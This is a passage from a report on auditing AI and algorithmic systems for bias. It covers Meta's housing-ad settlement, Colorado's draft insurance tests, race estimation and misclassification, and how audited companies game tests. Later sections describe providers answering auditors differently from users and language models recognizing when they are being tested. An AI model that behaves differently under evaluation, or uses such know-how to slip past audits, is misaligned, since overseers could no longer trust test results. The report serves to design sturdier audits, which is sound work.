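A defender of the standard could reply that every country applies its own laws to services offered there, and that most of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and privacy violations, would be uncontroversial in many countries. Cui and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that Chinese and non-Chinese models behaved similarly on questions about commercial violations and differed most on constitutional questions and socialist core values. The United States also sets political conditions for language models, but its rule covers what federal agencies buy, whereas China's filing system determines which services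 the public can use.

The reply is reasonable for discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, but it does not answer the objection to political censorship. Larger samples and better graders would make the discrimination test more useful to the people it is meant to protect, but they would also help the government suppress accurate information more consistently.

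## Numerical limits on disparities in Meta's advertising and Colorado insurance

China's standard sets one pass mark for 31 risks together, so it puts no separate limit on discrimination. Two American documents do limit differences between groups, and both depend on estimates of people's race. One is a 2022 settlement between the Justice Department and Meta over who sees housing ads. The other is a testing rule for life insurers that the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted in 2023 and has never adopted.

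### The gap between two audiences

The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when choosing who received housing ads (*United States v. Meta Platforms*). Even if an advertiser selected a neutral audience, Meta's software could still show the ad mostly to one group. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, software that raises or lowers an ad's bids for users' attention to bring the ad's audience closer to a target mix.

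The target mix comes from the eligible audience, meaning the recently active users who fit the advertiser's criteria. For each group, let *E* be its share of the eligible audience and *D* its share of the ad's impressions (the times Meta displayed the ad). The settlement calls the gap between them the variance, although it is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|, summed over the groups

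If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and 40 percent of an ad's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is 10 percent. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to close the gap.

When calculating *E*, Meta gives more weight to users who saw more ads in the previous 30 days. This weight is based on a count of all ads according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), but only of housing ads according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the settlement's outside reviewer. The two counts could give different baselines for the same ad.

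A limit of 10 percent is looser than the four-fifths rule. With two groups of equal size, it allows a split of 40 to 60, which is an impact ratio of 0.67. A limit of 5 percent allows 45 to 55, or 0.82. For small groups, the 10 percent limit can offer no protection. If Black users make up 10 percent of the eligible audience, Meta could give all their impressions to white users, for an impact ratio of zero, and the variance would still be exactly 10 percent.

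### The targets and the results

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads that stay within the limit, rather than requiring every ad to comply. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on these targets in January 2023, and the targets rose in three steps that year. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results from Guidehouse's fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

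| Variance | Target, April 30, 2023 | Target, August 31, 2023 | Target, December 31, 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The Justice Department said the final 10 percent targets covered "the vast majority of housing advertisements", but did not mention that they apply only to ads with at least 1,000 impressions. For all ads with at least 300 impressions, the corresponding targets are slightly lower, at 90.2 percent for sex and 80.1 percent for estimated race. One reason for the difference is that chance tends to produce larger variances in ads with fewer impressions. If each impression were an independent draw from an evenly split audience,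 an ad with 300 impressions would exceed a 5 percent variance by sex about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent of the time for an ad with 1,000 impressions.

Meta's commitment to the final targets lasted until the settlement's term ended on June 27, 2026.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated the variances and coverage from counts that Meta supplied for each ad. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which confirmed only Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse had no records of individual users from the reporting periods, so it tested Meta's procedure on artificial users.

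Meta adds random noise to its counts by estimated race, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's estimated race from the totals. In a 2023 test with about 10,000 artificial users, Meta processed the same data 30 times, and the variance of one ad ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent. On average, 33 percent of ads were within the 5 percent limit with the noise and 54 percent without it. In a 2024 test with almost 10 million artificial users a day, the noise changed coverage by less than a percentage point.

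Noise tends to make two similar distributions look less alike, which makes the limits harder for Meta to meet. But noise can help Meta if many ads are just above the limit, because some of them will fall below it by chance. Guidehouse found more of Meta's real ads just below the limits than just above them, and concluded that noise had not helped Meta pass. Imana and colleagues object that Meta could blame the noise for any discrepancy an outsider found.

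The cutoff for assigning race can matter even more. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability that the user belongs to it is above 50 percent. When Guidehouse raised the cutoff to 60 percent on the 2023 artificial data, without noise in either calculation, the share of ads within the 10 percent limit fell from 96.0 to 59.5 percent. On the 2024 data, the share rose from 78.1 to 80.5 percent with the same change. Guidehouse accepted 50 percent as standard practice. These tests cannot show how much the cutoff affected real ads, but they are a strong reason to set the cutoff before anyone sees the results.

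Guidehouse also examined impressions for which Meta did not know the user's sex or could not estimate race. It assumed the worst case, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits, by counting an ad as a failure whenever its totals by sex and by race differed widely. This lowered coverage for estimated race at the 10 percent limit from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1 percent.

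### Ways to meet the targets without widening access

The variance is calculated from the number of impressions, not the number of people who see the ad. Upturn (2025), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, gives the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, the variance is zero.

Coverage has a similar weakness because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect with about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience data. The 81 percent target would allow Meta to leave the largest 19 percent of these ads uncorrected, and those ads account for 79 percent of all impressions. Leaving out a random 19 percent of ads would exclude only about 19 percent of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta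 favored small ads, but Guidehouse's reports give no breakdown that would rule it out. Imana and colleagues recommend separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes.

### An outside experiment with 36 pairs of ads

To see what the system did in practice, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads, budgeting $20 for each ad. They turned the system on for one ad in each pair by labeling it as housing. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires the label on those and can reject them without it. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

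The researchers took their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so they could infer race from location.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by sex was below 5 percent in 15 of the other 18 pairs even without the system.

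This comparison is partly circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible audience, so Imana and colleagues estimated the target mix from the average of the ads with the system turned on, and those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many of the uploaded names Meta had matched to accounts. Black users made up 43 percent of the matched accounts, close to the estimated target of 42 percent, so the improvement is probably real.

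However, turning the system on reduced the average number of people reached with the same budget by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0 percent. The second finding largely follows from the first, because reaching 9.8 percent fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11 percent.

It is less clear whether the system improved anyone's access to housing ads. Imana and colleagues compared each group's exposure with and without the system only for the hair product, in six pairs of ads. In four of the six, both groups saw less of the ad with the system, an effect known as leveling down. But without the system, this ad's audience skewed toward Black women, so the system was supposed to reduce their share. A housing ad that skewed toward white users might have reached more Black users once Meta corrected it. The experiment therefore shows a more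 even distribution and a smaller audience, but not whether the people the lawsuit was meant to help saw more housing ads.

The loss of reach was avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the $20 equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and ran a separate ad for each group. In the great majority of cases, the separate ads reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Housing advertisers cannot do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting by race or sex, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

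Binding targets also seem to have made the system more effective. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported plans to extend the system beyond housing, and Meta later applied it to job and credit ads without agreed targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the Black share was 55 to 60 percent, not much below the 60 to 65 percent without the system. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences.

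### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores, or algorithms built on such data. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) lists race, religion, sex and disability among the characteristics the law covers. The testing rule the state published in September 2023 covered only race and ethnicity.

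The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* set out separate tests for approval decisions and premium rates. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race and compare the groups. A difference would count only if it was statistically significant and reached a minimum size. The insurer would then have to test individual variables to find which ones contributed to the difference. A positive result therefore called for further investigation but did not by itself establish unlawful discrimination.

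By July 2024, when the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on the draft, the life insurers' trade association had written its own version, but the state adopted neither. A separate governance rule already required insurers to describe their testing in annual reports, and the state had to waive that requirement because there was no standard to test against. ResourcePro's *The Colorado Division of Insurance Suspends Certain Data Testing Requirements* describes a waiver for reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now applies to life, auto and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules. The rest of the governance rule remains in force.

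### Estimating race from a name and an address

Insurers usually do not know their applicants' race, and Meta does not record its users' race. Both Meta's system and the Colorado draft solve this with Bayesian estimation, which starts from one piece of evidence and updates the probability with others. Meta uses surname and ZIP area, while the Colorado method adds the first name. Census data show how common each race is among people with a given surname and in a given area. The calculation is

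P(race | surname, first name, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results for all races must be scaled to add up to 1. In an invented example with two groups, 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40 percent are Black. Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's area, and twice as likely to have the applicant's first name. The scores are 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 × 2 = 2.4 for Black, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 / 3.0, or 80 percent. The estimate would be 67 percent without the first name and 40 percent with the surname alone. An insurer with a 50 percent cutoff would therefore classify the applicant as white if it used only the surname, and as Black if it also used the area.

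The formula assumes that, within each race, people's names are unrelated to where they live. It also relies on group averages, so it will tend to misclassify a Black applicant who has a common surname and lives in a mostly white suburb.

### How misclassification changes the measured gap

Suppose an insurer approves 90 percent of its 8,000 white applicants and 80 percent of its 2,000 Black applicants. The true gap is 10 percentage points. The method for estimating race labels 30 percent of the Black applicants as white and 5 percent of the white applicants as Black.

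| Label | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Black | 1,400 | 400 | 1,480 of 1,800 | 82.2% |
| Labeled white | 600 | 7,600 | 7,320 of 8,200 | 89.3% |

The measured gap is 7.0 points. Each labeled group contains people from the other one, which pulls the two approval rates together. If the errors are unrelated to approval, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of "Black" labels that are correct − share of "white" labels that are wrong)

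Here the multiplier is 0.78 − 0.07, or about 0.70. If a rule ignored gaps below 5 points, this insurer could have a true gap of 7 points and its measured gap would still fall below the limit on average. Collecting more applications would not help, because the error is systematic.

If the errors are related to approval, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose the 600 Black applicants labeled as white live in wealthier areas and the insurer approves 90 percent of them. If the overall approval rate for Black applicants is still 80 percent, the rate for the other 1,400 is about 76 percent. The measured gap is then 11.1 points, which is larger than the true gap. An insurer could estimate the size and direction of the error by asking a sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the labels.

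### Significance combined with a minimum difference

A significance test alone would flag trivial gaps at a large insurer. With 100,000 applicants in each of two groups, the difference between approval rates of 90.0 and 89.5 percent is statistically significant. If the test instead required only a minimum difference, it would flag chance results at a small insurer. Requiring both statistical significance and a minimum difference avoids these false alarms, which improves on using the four-fifths rule alone.

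Requiring a gap to be both statistically significant and above a minimum size makes false passes more common, because an insurer passes if either condition is not met. Suppose an insurer has 100 applicants in each group and true approval rates of 90 and 82 percent. The true gap is 8 points, well over a 5-point minimum. But in samples this small, an observed gap has to reach almost 10 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the insurer would pass about 63 percent of the time. Misclassified race would raise that figure. A regulator could reduce the problem by having small insurers combine several years of data, or by recording the result as inconclusive when the sample is too small to detect the minimum difference.

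### Colorado's general AI law and its replacement

Colorado also dropped a much broader set of duties before they took effect. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment and education, but set no numerical limit on disparities. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the act would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and would have introduced annual impact assessments.

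The Act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court temporarily blocked the Act's enforcement on April 27, after a federal lawsuit. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced the Act. The 2021 insurance law is separate from the Act.

The replacement applies from January 1, 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the annual impact assessments, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must instead notify people and keep records. People who receive an unfavorable decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

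Supporters of the change argued that the original duties would stifle innovation, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. The cost of an assessment is also harder to justify when the law does not specify what to measure. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use these tools and does not let individuals sue.

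Individual rights are also a poor substitute for measuring disparities. A rejected applicant can find a wrong date in a file but cannot tell from one decision whether a tool rejects one group more often than another. The attorney general could look for this pattern in companies' records if they cover everyone the tool assessed and include either race or the names and addresses needed to estimate it. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and a legal challenge by xAI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

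## Audited companies that adapt to the test

Small samples and misclassified race distort an audit even when everyone is honest. A company that knows the test in advance can also change the result without changing how its product treats people.

In the best-known example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a total of about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide.

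The tests were easy to recognize because regulations prescribe them second by second. In the main American test, a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) reports that the agency relied on these standard patterns and had no way to detect software that responded to them. Manufacturers had also been required to test privately owned cars since 2004, but the warning came from a 2014 study by West Virginia University researchers.

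A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told all manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". Good Morning America quoted EPA official Christopher Grundler as saying, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." The agency now varies the standard test patterns, adds new ones and measures emissions on the road with portable equipment. The Inspector General found that these tests had caught other manufacturers.

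The European Union added an on-road test for nitrogen oxides, required checks on cars already on the road and allowed third parties to run tests. The Court of Auditors reported a significant drop in diesel cars' emissions, but warned that manufacturers could optimize for the on-road test and still pollute heavily outside the conditions it covers. The first on-road limit was lenient, at 168 milligrams per kilometer compared with 80 in the laboratory. According to Transport & Environment, a campaign group that considered the extra allowance far too large, the Commission justified it by citing measurement uncertainty.

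Even without software that detects a test, official figures can also improve faster than real conduct. Between 2001 and 2016, the carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars fell by almost 31 percent in laboratory tests but by only an estimated 9 percent on the road. The EU introduced a new laboratory test partly to close this gap, but the Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might find loopholes in the new test too.

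### Four ways to adapt to an AI audit

An audited AI company can improve its result without improving its conduct in four ways:

- selecting favorable data or a favorable version of the model
- training the model on the known test, which raises the score more than it improves other answers
- answering auditors differently from users, as Volkswagen's cars did
- moving harm to cases that the metric does not count, which Meta's target for housing ads would have allowed because it ignored the size of each ad

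A company can adapt to a test without intending to deceive. A developer that tries many models and keeps the one with the best fairness score may have picked one that scored well by chance. Published test questions can end up in training data that a company collects from the internet. A rule that prohibits only deliberate manipulation would miss these cases, and intent is hard to prove.

### Models that look fair on one set of data

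Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, showed how choosing a model by its fairness score can go wrong. They used mortgage records from Boston and four common kinds of statistical model, all trained to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. They randomly split the records into training and test sets, measured the gap on the test set, and repeated this ten times. The table compares the average gaps with those from a single split.

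| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one selected division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair model on average, but the fairest on the selected division. A company that reported only this division could present its least fair model as its fairest. A developer that ran a single test could do the same unintentionally.

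The lowest of several noisy results is usually too low. With ten independent test samples, the lowest result will be on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true value. If the true gap is 10 points and the standard error is 3, a company that reports only the lowest of its ten results will typically report a gap of about 5.4 points.

A model can also be fair in one place and unfair in another. Black and colleagues trained and tested the same kinds of model on records from the county that includes Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest had looked fairest, with a gap of 1.0 percent, but in the new area its gap rose to 5.9 percent. The support vector machine's gap rose only from 1.1 to 2.7 percent, while logistic regression's rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percent. These demonstrations are small, so the exact figures will not apply elsewhere, but they show why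 an employer cannot assume that a vendor's result holds for its own applicants.

Even without changing its model, a company could choose an evaluation method that gives a favorable result. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that a fairness metric for the same model can vary widely depending on how the model is evaluated.

Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Filing the tests with a regulator would let an inspector check that a provider had set its metrics and thresholds beforehand, as the EU AI Act requires. The auditor should also use data that the developer did not have when it chose the model, because a registered test can still use an unrepresentative sample that happens to make the model look fair.

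### A ceiling on harm when the company knows the metric

A regulator can sometimes publish a metric and still limit how much harm a company can hide from it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, prove such a limit for recommender systems, which select posts or videos for users. In their example, an audit measures how much harmful content a platform recommends to a protected group such as children. A detector scores each item from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is at or below a threshold.

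The same harmful post can have several versions, with different captions or wording, and the detector may score some lower than others. A platform could then reduce its average score by switching to the lower-scoring versions while recommending just as much harmful content. To prevent this, the auditor groups equivalent versions and gives each one the highest score in its group, so that switching between them doesn't change the result.

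With this repaired score, the following limit holds:

true harm ≤ audited score ÷ coverage + disagreement

- **True harm** is the share of recommendations that are harmful.
- **Audited score** is the average repaired score of all recommendations, which cannot exceed the limit if the platform passes.
- **Coverage** is the repaired score of the harmful group that the detector scores lowest. It is not the share of harmful cases that the detector finds.
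- **Disagreement** is the largest share of recommendations that could go to items the audit has mislabeled as harmful or harmless.

In the proof, each recommendation from a group labeled harmful adds at least the coverage value to the total score, and every other recommendation adds zero or more. The share of recommendations from groups labeled harmful therefore cannot exceed the audited score divided by the coverage. The audit may also have mislabeled some harmful items, leaving them outside those groups, and the disagreement term accounts for them.

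With an audit limit of 0.20, coverage of 0.85 and disagreement of 0.10, the ceiling is

0.20 ÷ 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.335

In the worst case, a platform that passes could therefore be recommending harmful content 33.5 percent of the time, well above the 20 percent that a reader might infer from the limit. If coverage were 0.50, the worst case would be 50 percent. If the detector gave one harmful group a score of only 0.05, the formula would give more than 400 percent, which places no limit on the actual rate. A regulator should therefore publish the coverage of every harmful group and exclude from the guarantee any group that the detector can barely recognize.

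The ceiling holds only if the auditor fixes and publishes the groups in advance and the platform cannot invent versions outside them. The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the average score exactly, so an audit based on a sample would need a further allowance for sampling error.

The disagreement term is the hardest to establish. Agreement among annotators on 90 percent of items does not justify a value of 0.10, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few mislabeled items. Burnat and Davidson propose at least three independent judgments of every version in a harmful group. At a minute per judgment, a group of 20 versions would take about an hour of annotators' time, but a large platform would have very many groups.

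Deciding which versions are equivalent also involves a trade-off. In one example, a stricter definition reduced the risk of grouping items that differ in harm. But it split a harmful group in two, and coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.10, which made the overall ceiling useless at a limit of 0.20.

Burnat and Davidson tested the repair only on simulated data. In 500 simulated catalogs with a limit of 0.20, a platform that maximized its own benefit could pass the ordinary audit while recommending only harmful content. With the repaired score, harmful content fell to an average of 11.6 percent. An auditor of language models could use the same idea by scoring each question by the most biased answer across several equivalent wordings, but would have to work out a new guarantee for that test.

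### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The repaired score does not help if the company gives auditors answers that its users never receive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads it found. The library then made Meta's overall handling of scams look better to regulators than it was.

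Godinot and colleagues show that a company that knows the audit questions may need to change very few answers to pass. If an audit covers 200 men and 200 women and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, changing two answers is enough to bring the gap within the limit. Their protocol makes such changes harder to target by hiding which answers the auditor will use.

The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to the answers without revealing them. The auditor then draws a random sample from the pool and retrieves only those answers through private information retrieval. In effect, the auditor sends an encrypted request that the provider's computer can process without decrypting it. The provider cannot learn which answers the auditor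 has read, and the auditor learns nothing about the other answers.

Under this protocol, the provider can still falsify answers before it sends the digest. To catch this, the auditor includes some cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, for example from using the public service as an ordinary customer. A provider that cannot tell which cases the auditor will read has to falsify answers across the whole pool to be confident of passing, so it is more likely to change one of the known answers.

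In the experiments, the pool was twice the size of the audit sample. On a dataset about criminal defendants, with race as the protected trait, 50 known answers gave a 90 percent chance of detecting the manipulation, compared with 68 percent in an ordinary audit. On a collection of social media posts in which the smallest language group made up 8 percent, the chance was 2.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in an ordinary audit. The protocol therefore offers little protection when a group is small and the gap the company wants to hide is narrow.

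Even the better result depends on how cautious the provider is. The 90 percent figure is for a provider that falsifies 156 of the 2,778 answers in the pool, which removes the entire racial gap. The 68 percent figure, from the ordinary audit, is for a provider that falsifies only as many as it needs to pass, 39 of 1,389. Under the protocol, a provider willing to accept about an even chance of failing would need to falsify only about 78 answers. That is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the known answers would be no more likely to expose it. The protocol's more dependable benefit is that the provider can no longer be sure of passing.

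Retrieving yes-or-no decisions requires only modest computing power. Retrieving one took about a thousandth of a second from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million of them, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte database. The provider must also run its model on the whole pool, which would take more computing for a language model that writes long answers. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so a mismatch with a known answer would be weaker evidence of manipulation, and the auditor would have to compare how often each answer appears over many repetitions.

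### Models that recognize a test

A language model may behave differently during a test even if its developer has not told it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were tests. It measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

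The question itself raised the possibility of a test, so the result measures an ability. It does not show how often models consider that possibility unprompted or whether doing so changes their answers. However, the paper cites other experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behavior changed. The public records of real use may also differ from the traffic any one company receives.

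*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely heavily on a few phrases to recognize that they are being tested. Models approaching 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior, rely more on context and on benchmarks they have memorized. Rewording a famous bias test could therefore hide it from a small model but still leave it recognizable to a larger one.

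Bias audits are probably easy to recognize, because few real users ask a model to choose between two people who differ only in their names. An auditor of a hiring tool can make the test harder to recognize by sending complete résumés through the employer's normal software. Karvonen and Marks found more bias with realistic company information than with a simple prompt. This might be partly because the simple prompt was easier to recognize as a test, but the added information could also have changed the answers directly.

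Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting how recognizable a test is alongside its results. Auditors with access to a model's internal activity can also check it for signs that the model recognizes the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. A high score on either measure would be a reason to compare the result with the model's behavior in real use, though it would not prove the result wrong.

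### Public methods and secret questions

Keeping the questions secret is the simplest protection against training on the test. Companies can reasonably object that a law should tell them what to do, and that they cannot prepare for or challenge a test they have never seen. Officials could also use secret questions to apply a stricter standard than the one they announced. Both the Chinese regulator's own tests and GSA's first draft carry this risk.

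The EPA's approach avoids much of this conflict. The emissions limits are public, and so is the rule that pollution controls must work in normal driving. A manufacturer that follows this rule does not need to know which route the agency will drive. An AI regulator could likewise publish the definition of bias, the kinds of cases, the answer format, the scoring, the treatment of refusals, the limit and some sample questions. It would keep secret only the particular questions in the next test.

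But emissions are a physical quantity, while political neutrality depends on which questions the tester asks and which answers count as neutral. If the published method leaves these choices open, part of the standard is in the secret questions, where companies can't see it. A regulator could check for this by having two teams separately write questions based on the published method, then testing the same models with both sets. If the verdicts differed by more than sampling error could explain, companies could not have known what the rule required, and the regulator would have to make the method more specific.

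A provider that runs the model on its own servers can usually see every audit question, so the auditor should treat the questions as known after one use unless it has used a protocol that hides them. The auditor can then publish the questions, answers and scores so that the company can challenge errors such as a reversed answer key. If a company needs to challenge a result while the questions are still in use, an independent reviewer could examine them in confidence.

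### Registered protocols, retests and real traffic

Three broader defenses counter different kinds of adaptation. In a registered protocol, the company or auditor files the model version, data, metric and number of attempts before the test, then reports every result. In an unannounced retest, the auditor uses the product as an ordinary customer would. An audit of deployed traffic examines the decisions or answers that real people received.

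| Defense | Selecting data or versions | Training on the test | Answering auditors differently | Moving harm outside the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered protocol | Yes, if it covers all attempts | No | No | No |
| Unannounced retest | Detects a changed version | Only with new questions | Yes, if the tester is not recognizable | Only with a broader metric |
| Deployed traffic | Yes, if the auditor chooses the records | Yes | Yes, if the records are complete | Only with a broader metric |

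Registration is the cheapest of the three and would suit almost any audit mandate. It would expose the repeated attempts that China's standard lets a company leave unreported. But it cannot show whether customers use the registered model.

An unannounced retest can help detect whether a company has adapted its product to the audit. The auditor sends the same questions through the official audit channel and through an ordinary account, then compares the results. With 1,000 questions on each channel and about 5 percent biased answers, a difference of less than about 2 percentage points could easily be chance. A larger difference would need an explanation, which might be deception or an innocent software update. The retest would still be useful if the cause was an update, because the original audit would no longer describe the product.

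Deployed traffic gives the best evidence of what happens to real people, and a company cannot tailor its answers to an audit without changing its actual service. However, real applicants differ in their qualifications, their race is often unknown, and the auditor needs access to private records. The company usually supplies the data, as Meta did for Guidehouse's reviews. An auditor could test whether the company's records are complete by submitting some applications itself and checking that they appear with the correct decisions.

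The Court of Auditors expected the high cost of emissions tests to limit independent testing in the EU. Retesting a public chatbot costs far less, and outsiders can do it with an ordinary account if the terms of use permit it. Hiring tools are harder for outsiders to test because vendors sell them to employers, so an outside auditor would need help from an employer or from a regulator with the power to demand access.

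## Pass and fail decisions that account for measurement error

Even when nobody games a test, its result has a margin of error, and a pass or fail decision has to account for it. The main standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to have a decision rule, which states how it accounts for measurement uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, explains that the laboratory must agree on the rule with its customer unless the law or product standard already contains one. They should agree before testing, because the same measurement can pass under one rule and fail under another.

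### Guard bands

The simplest decision rule, which laboratories call simple acceptance, compares the measured value with the legal limit and ignores measurement error. When a measurement falls almost exactly on the limit, the verdict has about a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

A guard band moves the pass mark away from the legal limit. OIML's guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known to metrologists as JCGM 106, gives the example of waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per liter. Suppose a laboratory can measure mercury to within 1 nanogram, 95 percent of the time. With a guard band of 1 nanogram, it passes only samples that measure 9 or less. A sample that measures 9 has about a 2.3 percent chance of being over the limit. This protects the public but disadvantages the company, since water with a true level of 9.5 is legal but will usually fail.

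A guard band on the other side of the limit protects the tested party. The guide's example is a police radar with a standard error of 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 kilometers per hour, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar measures about 107 or more, so some speeding drivers will not get one.

ILAC lists common widths for a guard band that protects the public. The expanded uncertainty in the table is about half the width of a 95 percent interval.

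| Guard band | Highest chance that an item that passes is over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.83 × expanded uncertainty | 5% |
| 1 × expanded uncertainty | 2.5% |
| 1.5 × expanded uncertainty | 0.16% |

A wider band reduces false passes but increases false fails, so OIML treats the choice of pass mark as a business or policy decision. In ordinary laboratory work, the customer makes that decision and bears the risk. A vendor that commissions a bias audit is also the customer, but job applicants bear much of the risk of a false pass, so the law should set the decision rule.

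### Differences between laboratory tests and bias audits

Laboratories can check their instruments against a known quantity. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory that tests for the steroid nandrolone adds a known amount to ten clean samples and measures them. The results show how much the measurements scatter and whether they are consistently too high or too low. Nobody can supply a language model with a known amount of gender bias. An auditor can add an artificial disparity to the test data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, but this shows only that the method can detect a disparity of that kind.

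The guide also applies only to a single quantity with an "essentially unique true value". Gender bias does not meet this condition in the tests that Guey and colleagues compared, because the same models favored women on one test and men on another. A guard band around one test's score cannot account for how the result changes with the choice of test.

Finally, the guide assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it knows of. Bias auditors often cannot correct for the effects of wording, answer format or missing data. A guard band calculated from sampling error alone would make their results look more certain than they are.

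The impact ratio fits the laboratory model better than most bias scores do because it has a set formula and auditors can calculate its sampling error. Applicants whose race or sex is unknown remain a problem.

### One impact ratio, two verdicts

In an invented audit, a hiring tool advances 100 of 200 men (50 percent) and 86 of 200 women (43 percent). The impact ratio is 0.86, and the legal minimum is 0.8. The method used earlier for New York's example gives a standard error of 0.108 for the logarithm of the ratio:

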